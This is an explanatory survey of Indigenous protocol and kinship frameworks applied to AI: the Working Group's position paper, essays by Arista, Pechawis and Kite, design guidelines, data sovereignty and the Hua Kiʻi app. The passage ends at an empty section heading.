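# Kinship and Indigenous protocol frameworks as behavioural guidance for AI systems

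## What protocol, kinship and guardianship mean, and how they came to be applied to AI

Indigenous protocol frameworks for artificial intelligence (AI) are proposals for governing AI by the customary law and practice of particular Indigenous peoples. Scholars, artists, engineers and tribal organisations in North America, Hawaiʻi, Australia and Aotearoa (the Māori name for New Zealand) have written most of them since 2018. The proposals cover how people should build AI systems, who has authority over the data those systems learn from, and what people and machines might owe each other. They differ on many points, including whether a machine can be a relative.

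*Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024) follows the United Nations in using "Indigenous" for peoples who have historical continuity with societies older than European colonisation, long-lasting links to their territories, their own social, economic or political systems, and their own languages and cultures. Many nations fit that description, and their laws differ, so a term from one does not automatically carry over to another.

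### Protocol in a community and in a computer

The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), from the working group of the same name, broadly defines protocol as guidelines for starting, maintaining and changing relationships, whether with a person, an animal, a rock or the wind. It also uses the word for the proper way to behave in any activity, from a formal ceremony to a grandchild's dealings with a grandparent. Nations and the individual communities within them have their own protocols.

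Engineers also use "protocol" for an agreed standard that lets separate machines exchange messages. An email server can accept a message from a server it has never connected to before because both follow the same standard. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group sees a real similarity between the two meanings. A computing protocol describes what a machine must do to communicate and prescribes the behaviour its designers want to encourage, so it reflects their assumptions about what counts as data and as a successful exchange.

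Computing protocols and a community's protocol are only partly alike. Engineers want a standard to work identically everywhere, even between strangers, and the exchange ends once the message arrives. A community's protocol varies with the place and with who is addressing whom, and it serves a relationship that continues afterwards. A machine could reproduce a formal greeting word for word and satisfy any computing standard for text, but whether the greeting was proper would still depend on who gave it, to whom, and with what standing.

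### Kinship, reciprocity, guardianship and tikanga

In these frameworks, kinship is a web of relations with duties on each side, and in many Indigenous traditions it includes animals, plants, land and stones. The Plains Cree word *wahkohtowin* means the state of being related to others, within and beyond the immediate family. *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) includes a Hawaiian example from the historian Noelani Arista. In the story of Hāloa, the first kalo, or taro plant, grew from the buried body of a stillborn child, the elder brother of an ancestor of the Hawaiian people. Hawaiians pound kalo into poi, a staple food, and Arista writes that they still refrain from arguing at meals when poi is on the table. They can keep this small, specific duty without first deciding whether a taro plant has a mind.

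Reciprocity is the duty to give back within a relationship, so that both sides benefit. Hawaiian participants in the Working Group's discussions gave the example of making a fishing net. The maker repeatedly asks permission, gives thanks and gives back, through prayer, chant and song. By contrast, someone who buys a net in a shop has no further duties after paying for it.

Guardianship differs from ownership in what the holder may do. The Māori word for guardianship is *kaitiakitanga*, and the guardian, whether a person or a body, is the *kaitiaki*. For example, a cousin might keep a family's only set of recordings of a grandmother's songs. If she owned them, she could sell them to a record company or throw them out. As their guardian, she looks after them for the family and its descendants, so she can decide when to play them and can turn the record company away, but she cannot sell them.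 Notes from the Working Group's first workshop apply this idea to computing, stating that "we don't own any of the data" and that values and customs guide its use.

*Tikanga* is Māori law, custom and right practice, and it varies between iwi (tribes) and hapū (sub-tribes). The Working Group gives the example of Cheung and colleagues, who in 2007 drew on tikanga to develop protocols for handling human brain tissue. A biologist's protocol usually lists steps and chemical concentrations, but one based on tikanga must also cover how staff should behave towards tissue that came from somebody's relative. The Working Group treats this research as a model for AI because it combined customary teaching with current scientific practice without giving up either.

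### How the ideas reached AI

The Working Group names two starting points, among many, for this work. The earlier is a one-day robotics workshop held at a Sydney school in November 2014 for twenty Indigenous children aged eight to twelve. *Indigenous Knowledge Systems and Pattern Thinking* (Abdilla and Fitch 2017) describes the day. Angie Abdilla, a palawa (Tasmanian Aboriginal) designer, ran the workshop in consultation with the Gadigal elder Allen Madden, and Robert Fitch, a non-Indigenous roboticist, advised. The children drew Aboriginal Sydney in chalk on a courtyard, with Gadigal country in the middle and the Dharug, Dharawal and Guringai nations around it. They then programmed small Lego robots to follow a course across the boundaries, while Abdilla related the protocols for crossing from one nation's country into another's to the protocols of code.

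The comparison was a teaching device. The robots carried out motion commands the children had entered and could not acknowledge a boundary. Mentors and teachers reported that the children were keen to continue, which is evidence about the lesson. The workshop did not test Abdilla and Fitch's larger suggestion that Indigenous ways of seeing a whole web of relationships could improve the design of robots and AI.

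The other starting point is the 2018 essay. It grew out of conversations about Hawaiian ways of thinking about technology that Arista had with Jason Edward Lewis, a professor of computation arts at Concordia University in Montréal. When a journal invited replies to "Resisting Reduction", a manifesto by the technologist Joi Ito, Arista sent Lewis the call. They wrote the essay in reply, with the Plains Cree artist Archer Pechawis and the Lakota artist Suzanne Kite. It proposed widening the human "circle of relationships" to include AI systems.

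The Working Group then met twice in 2019 on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu, funded mostly by CIFAR, a Canadian research institute. According to the position paper, thirty-five people accepted invitations to the first workshop, on 1 and 2 March. *Indigenous Protocol Artificial Position Paper Released*, from Abdilla's consultancy Old Ways, New, gives the number as forty. Most came from Māori, Kanaka Maoli (Native Hawaiian), Cree, Lakota, Coquille, Aboriginal Australian and other Indigenous communities, and a minority were non-Indigenous. They included engineers, artists, linguists and keepers of customary knowledge. Their central question was what relationship people should have with AI from an Indigenous perspective.

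At the meeting, the organisers followed protocol as well as discussing it. Hosts opened the first day with an ʻawa ceremony (ʻawa is a drink made from the kava plant), which reminded those present of their obligations to their communities. Many participants feared that outsiders would misuse traditional knowledge shared in the room. To keep private what needed to stay private, the group agreed to use the audio recordings only internally and to have everyone review the position paper before publication. This protocol limited what entered the written record, and therefore what any later AI system could learn from it.

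A smaller group of thirteen returned from 26 May to 2 June to write and to build a prototype app that recognises an object and gives a Hawaiian word or phrase for it. The position paper is dated 30 January 2020, and Davidson (2020) announced it for CIFAR that July. It includes design guidelines, essays, stories, poems and an account of the prototype.

The paper's contributors state that they do not represent their own nations, let alone all Indigenous peoples. "Making Kin with the Machines" made the same statement in 2018. Pechawis went further in his part of that essay and wrote that on AI he speaks for no one but himself. The Working Group offers the paper as a place to begin and warns that reading it does not replace a relationship with a specific community, so a developer who followed all of it would still not have any nation's consent.

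A parallel movement for Indigenous data sovereignty was also taking up AI. It holds that Indigenous peoples have authority over data from or about them. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* recounts how Canada's federal government misused data to surveil and exploit Indigenous communities, and even erased information about them. One response was the First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP). OCAP puts ownership first, whereas the notes from Honolulu reject the word. The two positions may be closer in practice than they sound, since both restrict outsiders' use of data, but they rest on different ideas of what a community's own members may do with it.

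Some people took part in both lines of work. Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, attended the first Oʻahu workshop, and in 2021 they gave a public talk on data sovereignty. The position paper's guidelines include respect for data sovereignty, and some organisations have written the claim to it into data licences.

The workshops led to a larger research programme, Abundant Intelligences, which began on 1 March 2023 and is funded until 28 February 2029. Lewis directs it with Hēmi Whaanga, a Māori linguist at Massey University who attended both workshops. A Canadian government fund awarded it more than 22 million Canadian dollars, according to SSHRC's *Indigenous-Led AI*. The University of Hawaiʻi's *Improve AI through Indigenous knowledge* (2023) lists 37 co-investigators and collaborators at the start, and there are now 48. They work in local teams called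 "pods", which bring researchers together with the knowledge-holders of a place. The first three pods were in Alberta, Hawaiʻi and Aotearoa, and Kite now leads another at Bard College in New York State.

In their article on the programme, Lewis and colleagues argue that the AI industry's underlying problem is epistemological, meaning that its engineers work from too narrow an idea of knowledge and intelligence. They propose "abundance" as the alternative aim and define it to include reciprocity, generosity and leaving more for future generations than the present one takes. This is a research agenda, better judged by the programme's planned results, which include new design guidelines and working systems.

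In July 2026, graduates of a seven-week training course showed prototypes they had built, including a dental-care app that stores health data locally, at a two-day gathering held by Abundant Intelligences and Mila, an AI institute in Montréal. At the gathering, the Diné (Navajo) geneticist Krystal Tsosie described how companies use health data from Indigenous communities and then charge more for the resulting treatments than those communities can afford. She argued for keeping samples and data on ancestral lands and for letting community members set the research questions.

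Aotearoa's first Indigenous Tech Summit, in Wellington, brought together Māori and other Indigenous technology leaders from around the world to discuss AI, data and control. Te Ao Māori News interviewed Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes (Te Arawa, Ngāti Porou), who led a workshop there on the gap between principles and practice and has written a book on Indigenous AI governance. She said the biggest risk was large technology companies taking Māori data. She also fears that their systems reduce te reo Māori, the Māori language, to one standard form and lose the dialects of the different iwi. She offered no measurement of that loss in the interview, but researchers could check the claim.

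### Whom a framework addresses, and what kind of instruction it gives

Two questions make that gap easier to examine, whether the text is an essay, a licence or a set of guidelines. Who is the addressee, meaning the person or system whose behaviour the text is meant to guide? And is that guidance a rule, a principle or a deferral?

To illustrate the difference, suppose a museum volunteer uploads a 1960s recording of an elder from a nearby nation singing a chant, and asks an AI assistant for a transcript and an English translation to put on the museum's website.

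A rule ties a specific action to a specific condition. Suppose an assistant's instructions read: "Do not transcribe a recording that its community has labelled as restricted." The assistant looks for a label and declines if it finds one. Two systems with the same instruction should behave alike. The rule's weakness is that it doesn't cover unlabelled recordings, and a tape from the 1960s may well have no label.

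A principle such as "Treat a community's knowledge with respect, and see that the community benefits" sets an aim but doesn't specify the action. Citing this principle, one assistant might make the transcript and suggest crediting the singer and sending her family a copy, while another might decline to prepare the chant for a public website.

A deferral specifies who decides, as in "The community's knowledge-holders decide who may copy its chants." A knowledge-holder is someone whom a community recognises as entitled to state and apply its law or knowledge. The assistant cannot settle the question by reasoning better about the chant, because the decision belongs to someone else. It can tell the volunteer so, help to draft a letter to the nation, and leave the transcript until an answer comes. A principle also leaves the outcome open, but it lets whoever reads the text decide. To be usable,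 a deferral has to identify the people to ask and specify what happens in the meantime. If it does neither, one assistant will go ahead and another will refuse, without any decision from the knowledge-holders.

The addressee matters as much as the wording. If the rule about labels addresses the museum, the museum should stop the volunteer before the upload. If it addresses the developer, it is a reason to build software that can read such labels. It directly governs the reply only if it addresses the running assistant. One document may also mix all of these, so the questions have to be asked of each sentence. For example, the Working Group writes that an AI system's place in the circle of relationships will depend on specific communities and their protocols. That sentence is a deferral, and it appears in guidelines for the people and institutions that develop AI.

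## The view that AI systems are relations to whom obligations are owed

In his manifesto, Joi Ito warned against treating people as tools and wrote approvingly of engineering guidelines that put human well-being at the centre of AI design. Lewis and colleagues shared his worry in their 2018 reply, but argued that people who put human flourishing first still treat everything else as something to use. They wanted people to treat AI systems "respectfully and reciprocally", including robot dogs and background programs on a network as well as any future machine with general intelligence.

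This view takes its account of respect from the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who described it as two attitudes. People discipline themselves to act responsibly towards other forms of life, and they try to reach agreements with them on terms that suit both sides. Anyone can practise self-discipline towards a river or a chatbot without knowing what goes on inside it, but for an agreement with an AI system, the system would have to be able to accept or refuse.

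The essay also argues from history. Its four authors write that scientists and preachers once declared their peoples non-human, and that the excuses people make for enslaving whatever resembles a human being corrupt every human relationship, including those of the supposed master. This argument would hold even if no machine ever felt anything, because the harm is to people. For the same reason, a reader could accept a duty not to behave like a slave owner but deny that anyone owes that duty to the machine. Arista, Pechawis and Kite each draw on their own nation's thought to argue for kinship itself.

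### Hāloa, pono and mana

Arista begins her proposal with a pun on *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land. She writes it as "ʻĀIna", to include the letters AI, and suggests that people treat these systems as they would all that nourishes and supports them. Her model is Hāloa, the elder brother who became the first kalo plant and has fed the generations since.

Arista translates *pono* as correct, harmonious, balanced and beneficial. She also uses it as a measure of the quality of life, which people can judge only by the health of the land and the people together. To show that a chatbot is *pono*, a company would have to consider not only whether its customers are happy but also, say, the river that cools its data centre and the people whose work the chatbot replaced.

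Arista objects that people now imagine AI as a tool or slave that increases its developers' wealth and *mana* (power, life force and prestige). She argues that this one-sided power unbalances relations both between people and AI and among people, and puts at risk the earth's capacity to sustain anyone.

All of this is guidance for people. They should ask who gains power from a system, consider later generations as well as their own, and be humble enough to learn from new things, including AI. Arista does not say what an AI system should do. Her comparison with land implies that AI ought to nourish people, but its builders would have to make sure it does.

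Her own teaching shows how hard it would be to fill this gap by writing a Hawaiian value into a system's instructions, for example as the single line "act with *aloha*". In 2015 she started a Facebook group, "365 Days of Aloha", to teach the public that *aloha* means more than love, hello and goodbye. She found that written definitions were not enough, so she added recordings of songs, chants and hula. She also asked readers to correct her mistakes.

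The comparison with kalo is also weak because Hawaiians' duties to the plant rest on descent and on generations of being fed, neither of which applies to a chatbot. Kekuhi Kealiʻikanakaʻoleohaililani suggested a reply at the first workshop of the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, where she taught a chant. She described a program as the offspring of a human being and the minerals in the hardware. The maker's faults go into it, she said, and "some of you is in it". On her account, the responsibility begins with whoever builds the program. That gives a developer a reason for care, but it explains little about what a user owes to a system someone else made.

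### Keith Goulet and the dinner guests

Pechawis sets his part of the essay in an imagined future in which machines are conscious and mix with people through avatars. He begins with the grammar of Plains Cree, which sorts everything into animate and inanimate without ranking one above the other. A thing can change category, as certain toys do when a child plays with them and they become animate. A record player is animate, but a record, a radio and a television set are not. Since both animate and inanimate things have a place in wahkohtowin, a machine would not have to be alive to have one.

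In early 2018 Pechawis and his wife gave a dinner for mostly Native friends from several nations, and he raised the possibility of accepting AIs into their circle of kinship. Most of the guests opposed it, some so vehemently that it surprised him. One guest later explained by email that they were cautious because AI had already been advanced as "exploitative, capitalist technology".

In May Pechawis telephoned Keith Goulet, a keeper of Cree language and knowledge on whose advice he relied. When Pechawis asked whether "we" would accept AIs as kin, Goulet began with how people would address them. An AI that was a younger person would be *nisîmis*, "my younger brother or sister", and one that was an older sister would be *nimis*. There would also be forms for uncles and aunts. Pechawis then asked whether Goulet would accept an AI into his own circle. After some thought Goulet answered, "yes,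 but with a proviso". As an example, he said that he, like most people, would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. He also thought that many Cree people would flatly refuse to accept AIs, and Pechawis agreed that this was likely.

Goulet's kin terms show that the language already has words for a new relative, but a speaker has to choose among them according to who is older. A model released last month is younger than its users by the calendar, but it may have learned from writing that is centuries old, and Goulet did not say which kind of age would count. His proviso is about treatment, so an AI could belong to the circle and still be owed less than a grandchild, or something different. He did not say what a person should do for a nisîmis that is a machine.

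Pechawis concluded that acceptance depends on several things, especially how human or how natural the newcomer seems. This fits the guest's email poorly, because the guest objected to the purposes for which people have built AI, and a more humanlike machine would not answer that objection. The dinner and the telephone call show that people who share the idea of a wide circle of kinship can disagree sharply about whether AI belongs in it. They cannot show what Cree people in general think, and Pechawis did not present them as a survey.

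Pechawis fears, and expects, that anonymous, very powerful AIs will work for governments and corporations, guided by the same values that fostered genocide against Indigenous people. He therefore wants Indigenous people to build AI themselves, using programming languages grounded in Cree or other Indigenous understanding. He admits that they could build only a tiny fraction of the world's systems, because Indigenous people make up only about 5% of the population in Canada and 2% in the United States.

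Pechawis proposes hospitality for other people's machines. Indigenous hosts could teach their languages to self-aware AIs that were curious about people, bring them into cultural life and, depending on the AI and the hosts, perhaps invite them to sacred ceremonies. The AIs would have to take an interest and learn the language, but Pechawis describes this as a possibility, not a duty. He calls his guests' fears well grounded, but still believes that Cree understanding makes the machines kin and that people should imagine the relationship from love instead of fear.

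### Kite on stones and the making of relatives

Kite draws on the Lakota concept of *wakȟáŋ*, which she takes to mean sacred or holy and also glosses as that which cannot be understood. In Lakota cosmology, a powerful entity, Tákuškaŋškaŋ, gives beings their breath and spirit. People can see spirits, draw them out and even bribe them, but cannot create them. An engineer therefore could not put a spirit into a machine, nor could a machine wake up and give itself one, as in science fiction. Kite asks instead whether machines already contain spirits.

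Kite's question depends on interiority, an anthropologist's term for what English speakers usually call mind, soul or consciousness. In Lakota thought, animals, rocks, trees, the weather, regalia and weapons all have it. Her grandfather, Standing Cloud (Bill Stover), described the stones in his hand as ancestors who would speak through him to help people. Computers contain materials from the earth, so in Kite's view anyone who forms a relationship with AI also forms one with the stones and the mines they came from.

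The *huŋká* is a Lakota ceremony for making human relatives, which Kite uses to show what any relationship requires. In the account she quotes from the ethnographer J. R. Walker, someone who wishes to become huŋká should first consider whether he can provide the feasts. He should give all his possessions for the occasion and ask his relatives and friends to give as well. A company that advertises its chatbot as "part of the family" makes no such gifts. The ceremony also relates the person to others who have been through it.

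Kite rejects the order of most debates about the moral standing of machines, in which people ask what they owe a system only after trying to establish whether it is conscious or intelligent enough. She writes that Lakota ontology (the Lakota account of what exists) makes it "irrelevant" which entities qualify as relations or have enough intelligence to deserve relationships. In that account, non-humans already have a standing no lower than that of humans, so a person's task is to learn how to act correctly towards them. Her reason is partly moral. The line between persons and things can move, and she argues that nothing is safe from enslavement while people can enslave even a single object.

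A sceptic may object that if everything qualifies as a relation, the claim cannot distinguish a language model from a toaster. Kite does make distinctions, but they depend on particular relationships. In *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI* (2022), an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, Lewis recalled her saying that all stones are capable of speaking but only some will speak to you. He added that other nations don't regard stones as relations at all. So a Lakota person who follows Kite might respect every stone but have a close relationship with only a few. Someone would still have to judge whether a particular AI system "speaks" to anyone, and passing a consciousness test would not settle that.

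Kite asks people to acknowledge non-humans as beings, to give as well as take, and to trace their devices back to the mines, an idea she later turned into a protocol for building hardware. She asks nothing of the AI, and in her grandfather's account the stones help because they want to.

### Helpers, companions and an eel elder

In 2019 the Working Group began to describe the AI's side of the relationship. Anishinaabe participants proposed the *oskabewis*, or *skabe*, an unobtrusive but respected helper at ceremonies. The group adopted "AI as skabe" as one of its five themes. It saw this role as a middle ground between AI as slave and AI as tyrant, extremes it illustrated with the films *Blade Runner* and *Terminator*. Lewis writes that the skabe could be a model for the support AI gives and the obligations people would owe it in return.

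Unlike "kin", "skabe" names a job, so a designer can learn something about conduct from it. A helper at a ceremony supports the participants and does not take over. Lewis does not list what people would owe such a helper. The workshop notes mention gratitude, and one entry equates thanking a system with thanking a relative. Another records a worry that elders might end up talking only to non-human stand-ins, which is a reason to keep the helper's role small.

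"Quartet", a sequence of poems by Lewis with a prose description, gives machines duties of their own. A Hawaiian child grows up with three AIs, which he wears as kukui-nut jewellery. One, AKO-akamai, is based on love of the land, responsibility and family, and its first duty is to preserve abundance for future generations. Another, Aanissin, draws on Blackfoot ideas of a world in constant flow and looks across past, present and future. The third, Heʻe, is modelled on an octopus and translates Aanissin's strange perceptions into terms AKO-akamai can use. AKO-akamai then suggests what the child might do.

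This is speculative design, and Lewis credits science-fiction novels for parts of it. The duty to preserve abundance is a principle, and Lewis gives no rule for cases where the family's needs conflict with the land's. The reciprocity is also incomplete, because Lewis describes how the AIs serve the child and develop with him but says little about what he owes them.

Ashley Cordes, a media scholar and citizen of the Coquille Nation in Oregon, argues that trust and care must go both ways, and that AIs have needs: clean and nourishing data, security, a comfortable temperature and a "capacity for fulfillment". A healthy "data diet" depends on the system's task. A lending system needs financial data, but a borrower's race, weight, height and education may be junk that leads to biased loans. Too much data may also lead a system to find connections that aren't real. Cordes adds that the people who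 create and look after the data should be properly paid.

Most of these needs are also the needs of people. A bank has good reason to leave race out of a lending model for the borrowers' sake, whether or not the model is a relative, though bias can remain because an address may stand in for race. But fulfilment would be owed to the AI alone, and Cordes gives no evidence that a lending model can be fulfilled or frustrated. She responds with a gift, a design for a necklace of dentalium shells, the Coquille's traditional currency, as an outlet for the AI's stories, data and dreams. She acknowledges that the gift follows human customs of giving.

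Michelle Lee Brown, who is Euskaldun (Basque), designed the AI that has the most specific instructions. Her people lived with eels for centuries before overharvesting and other changes disrupted the relationship. She wants to restore it through a virtual-reality experience in which an Eel Elder teaches in Basque. The moon, the season and the player's location determine whether the Elder teaches and what it teaches.

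Brown specifies what the Elder does when a player ignores the calendar. If someone starts at the wrong time, the Elder may not appear. If a player who knows part of its song sings to it, it will come close and swim around them, but it won't begin the lesson. If an experienced player lifts an arm to force the lesson to start, it shakes its head, clicks goodbye and leaves. Someone who quits without the proper ending may find it absent next time and have to rebuild the relationship.

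The Elder's refusals follow rules that a computer could carry out, since software can calculate the phase of the moon. Brown could write these rules because she drew on one coastal region's practices and gave the AI a definite role as a teaching elder, so she did not have to derive them from the general idea that AI is kin. The wider purpose is to get players to care for living eels, whose numbers are falling, so the AI also helps meet a duty to another relative.

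### From "kin" to a particular duty

Suppose a nation's language school has used an AI tutor for four years, and the supplier wants to delete it and install a better one. If the tutor is a relation, what does the school owe it? A school that followed Arista would ask who gains power from the change and what harm it does to the land, and could decide either way. Goulet's proviso would let the school treat the tutor quite differently from a human teacher. If the tutor is a skabe, it has earned thanks, but the school may not have to keep it in service for ever. Brown's rule about proper endings applies to ending a lesson and does not cover deleting the tutor.

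The school therefore can't decide whether to agree to the deletion from kinship alone. It would also need to know which relation the tutor is, and what its community expects of people in that relation. A defender can fairly reply that human families work the same way. A man may be expected to cook for a woman's funeral because he is her nephew in a particular community, but not simply because she is family. The Hawaiian custom of not arguing over poi likewise depends on a known story, a particular food and an occasion.

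Lewis told The Good Robot that relations with non-human beings depend on protocol about who talks to them and how, and on a community's stories of earlier conversations. Few communities have such stories about AI, so somebody has to create them. Scott Benesiinaabandan, an Anishinaabe artist in the Working Group, wrote one in the form of his people's sacred stories. A boy must wrestle an old woman in the forest to win a device that will cure his dying village. Before the last match he throws down the knife, arrows and moccasins his family gave him, and finds he can barely remember the people who made them. The story may help Anishinaabe listeners think about AI, but it doesn't provide a rule for how an AI tutor should behave.

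The kinship view has one practical effect even outside communities that have such a protocol. A developer who accepts it can no longer justify how people use a system by saying that it is only a tool, and must give some other reason. The view changes the developer's attitude more than it specifies duties. Readers who want guidance specific enough to check will find little of it here, though those who think duties can come only from actual relationships will not expect a general theory to supply them.

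### Local frameworks and general guidelines

Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they did not know whether such distinctive frameworks could scale into general guidelines for ethical relationships with AI, but that they had to try. The difficulty comes from their own account of knowledge, which ties it to particular places and does not treat abstraction as a higher form of thought. Combining Hāloa, wahkohtowin and wakȟáŋ into one guideline would mean removing the land, the language and the ceremony from each. Lewis made a similar point about technology in 2022, when he said that tools built for hundreds of millions of people had overwritten much of what matters to local communities.

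In Abundant Intelligences, Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez approach the problem through the definition of intelligence. They criticise the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define it as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They welcome the attention to environments but object that the definition still treats intelligence as the property of a self-contained individual. They argue that intelligence depends on the social, cultural and material relations that exist before the individual does.

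They also point out that Legg and Hutter drew on a 1994 statement by Linda Gottfredson that compared racial groups by their IQ scores. That history explains their distrust of Legg and Hutter's definition, but their objection about self-contained individuals has to be judged separately. If they are right, engineers cannot judge how intelligent a system is without looking at the community and land around it. That still wouldn't settle what anyone owes the system, because a person could accept their view of intelligence and owe duties only to people and land.

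The programme's team in Hawaiʻi traces its work on soil health to Arista's punning idea of ʻĀIna. According to the article, existing agricultural AI tools concentrate on extracting more from the land. The team is designing tools that combine soil science with Hawaiian knowledge of how landscapes have changed and how they are connected, to help farmers and others give back to the soil they use. This use of AI to care for the land differs from Arista's 2018 suggestion that people treat AI as they would the land.

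## The view that protocol should govern how AI is designed and built

A design team can follow protocol while building a system without first deciding whether the system is a relative. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group wrote seven "Guidelines for Indigenous-centred AI Design" for any person, company or government that wants to develop AI responsibly with Indigenous communities. The group labelled them version 1, expects individual nations to adapt them, and does not rank them. It lists no violations, but the wording of the guidelines implies some.

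### The seven guidelines

Suppose a software company is working with a nation on a river to build a tool that forecasts salmon runs.

*Locality* means designing the tool in partnership with a specific community, so that the tool can respond to that community and help care for it. The company would break this guideline if it designed a product for "Indigenous fisheries" in general and then looked for a nation to try it.

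Under the heading *Relationality and reciprocity*, a primary design goal is to encode how people and non-humans depend on each other. A salmon forecast that counted only tonnes of catch, and left out the bears and trees the salmon feed, would not meet this goal. Although the heading includes reciprocity, the text under it contains no instruction to give anything back.

The guideline *Responsibility, relevance and accountability* puts the community first. If the nation wants the forecasts withheld in a poor year and the company's investors want to sell them, selling them would breach the guideline. This is one of the few disputes the guidelines would settle.

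The guideline *Develop governance guidelines from Indigenous protocols* covers the rules for AI's use, role and rights. The group accepts that communities will have to adapt old protocols and develop new ones. A company that kept its standard ethics policy and added an opening prayer would break this guideline, because the policy would still be based on the company's own ideas.

Under the guideline *Recognize the cultural nature of all computational technology*, designers should know their own assumptions and make room for other people's. Outsiders can't easily check whether designers know their assumptions, but they can see when a sign-up form has space for only two parents in a community where a mother's sisters also count as a child's mothers.

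*Apply ethical design to the extended stack* covers a system's layers of hardware and software. The team should consider every component, from the extraction of its materials and energy to their return to the earth, and should do no harm. The company would break this guideline if it checked its model for bias but never asked where the metals in its servers came from. Taken literally, "do no harm" would stop the project, since every computer on sale depends on mining. The group does not say how much harm a team may accept.

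*Respect and support data sovereignty* means letting communities control how anyone collects, analyses and uses their data. Training the forecast on the nation's catch records without its agreement would be the clearest breach of all seven guidelines.

### A sweat lodge as a building procedure

Kite drew on her family's teachings about stones to address the problem of materials in "How to Build Anything Ethically", an essay in the position paper. She wrote it in discussion with her cousin Corey Stover, her aunt Melita Stover Janis and Benesiinaabandan. Doing something in a "Good Way" means following ethical protocol and looking seven generations ahead.

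A sweat lodge is a covered frame of willow poles in which people pray and purify themselves in steam from heated stones. In a table, Kite sets the steps for building one beside the steps for building a computer to house an AI, and adds a list of questions.

| Step | Sweat lodge | Computer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Serve as Fire Keeper for someone else; wait for a vision before starting alone | Study with knowledge-keepers who understand computing, ethics and mining | Who are the elders and knowledge-keepers? |
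| Need | Prayer, medicine, purification | A home for an AI program | None |
| Stakeholders | Stones, plants, animals, people, spirits | The raw materials, their environment, and communities from the mine to the user | Who is affected, human or not, past, present or future? |
| Materials | Tobacco, or a piece of hair, in return for whatever the builder takes | Fair wages; repair of the land; research into devices with no newly mined material | What does the work need? How does compensation affect those who receive it? |
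| Construction | A prayer at each crossing of the poles | Circuits with symbolic as well as practical design; tobacco at each step | Which methods are ethical? |
| Internal parts | Fire Keepers gather wood and build the fire | Care in arranging the processor and memory | How should the team prepare the parts? |
| Running | Singers wake the stones and ask for help | A programmer starts the code | How can it run ethically? |
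| Transformation | Water becomes steam | Electric current becomes information | What changes? |
| Welcome | A feast | A name, and an announcement to the stakeholders | Is the result transparent to those affected? |
| Use and end | Covers come off; the materials return to earth | Repair, reuse and recycling | How can its use, and its end, be ethical? |

Stover's rule, the most usable, is that people should not take what the earth cannot replace in a reasonable time, and should sometimes look elsewhere "instead of decimating an entire family of willows". Metal ores, unlike willows, do not grow back, so the rule leads directly to Kite's goal of computers that need no new mining.

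The procedure is weakest at establishing whether a computer is needed. Kite says a lodge must begin with a need, but the only need she gives for the computer is to host an AI in an object made in a Good Way, and none of her eleven questions is about whether to build it at all. She also proposes eight "protocol streams" for a complete AI system, including data collection, software architecture, compensation and oversight. Applying every question to every stream would require 88 answers. Kite acknowledges that some of her ideas are not yet possible, and that others would require radical change in how technology companies operate.

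### Hua Kiʻi

The second Oʻahu workshop tested a smaller version of the design view in practice. In one week, six Indigenous people built the workshop's app, Hua Kiʻi, which gives the Hawaiian names of objects in a user's photograph. Michael Running Wolf (Northern Cheyenne) set up the image recognition, Caleb Moses (Māori) assembled the dictionary and Joel Davison (Gadigal and Dunghutti) designed the interface. Caroline Running Wolf (Crow) managed the project. Arista and Isaac ʻIkaʻaka Nāhuewai Pang, a Hawaiian musician and graduate student, supplied the knowledge of the language.

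Protocol affected several decisions. The team considered Crow, Gadigal and Northern Cheyenne but chose Hawaiian out of respect for its hosts. Arista and Pang took part from the first brainstorming session, whereas people on earlier projects had often brought them in to vouch for a product's authenticity. Pang chose the name. *Hua* means a word, fruit or seed, and *kiʻi* means an image, or to fetch or pluck, so the name suggests that the language is ripe fruit that will go to waste if nobody picks it. Icons replaced English instructions in the interface.

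The software was harder to change. The team had no time to train their own model and no collection of images to train it on, so they spent an afternoon comparing models built around English. One with a thousand-word vocabulary could identify a dog's breed but could not label it simply "dog". The team chose a free model with 90 categories, including fire hydrants and skis. Hawaiian has no word for skis. Moses collected translations from an online dictionary, and Arista and Pang corrected them and filled the gaps.

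Arista and Pang used different words for "backpack", so they asked other Hawaiians on Facebook. As Moses recalled in Dragonfly's *Documenting indigenous perspectives on AI* (2019), they "just got more words". Arista found that people from Maui and Hawaiʻi island favoured one set of terms and people from Oʻahu and Kauaʻi another. In Cheyenne, a smoking pipe has one name when assembled and a different one when someone takes it apart to put it away. Moses's table suited neither case because it matched each English label to a single translation.

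The planned remedy was to let users suggest words and vote for the ones they preferred, with the votes changing how certain the app appeared. This would record more dialects, but speakers from the most populous island could outvote everyone else. Beginners would also have the same say as Arista, who argues in the same position paper that authority over language should rest on expertise.

The team finished only the Hawaiian version, which it called "an English AI app with a veneer of Hawaiian". Most importantly, the team had not trained a model to recognise things that matter to Hawaiians. For Cheyenne, Moses's software produced up to five likely translations for each object, which a person still had to review. The team also postponed a feature that would offer the languages of the user's location, and noted that people may dispute whose land it is.

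They also found that their technical approach resembled that of Kupu, an existing Māori app. Protocol had changed who made the decisions and how they treated words, but had hardly affected the engineering. A later release, *Hua Ki'i static website version for ICLDC 2021*, lets another community put its own words into the dictionary file, but this does not change which objects the model can recognise.

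Some Hawaiian developers have since started by collecting data. Kamehameha Schools' *Lend your leo to new ʻōiwi-run app meant to amplify ʻōlelo Hawaiʻi* describes Lauleo, an app Mahelona helped create, which records people speaking Hawaiian to train speech-to-text software. UH Hilo (2025) announced a week-long contest in which teams of at least four people had to read aloud for a combined four hours to compete for cash prizes.

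One hope for Lauleo is that it will transcribe old recordings of native speakers. Arista cites an estimate that fewer than 300 native speakers are still living. She also observes that the Hawaiian spoken in immersion schools differs markedly from that of the elders who taught her. A system trained mostly on younger readers might therefore do worst on the old recordings people most want transcribed. Its developers could test this by measuring its errors separately for younger speakers and elders.

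### Country Centred Design

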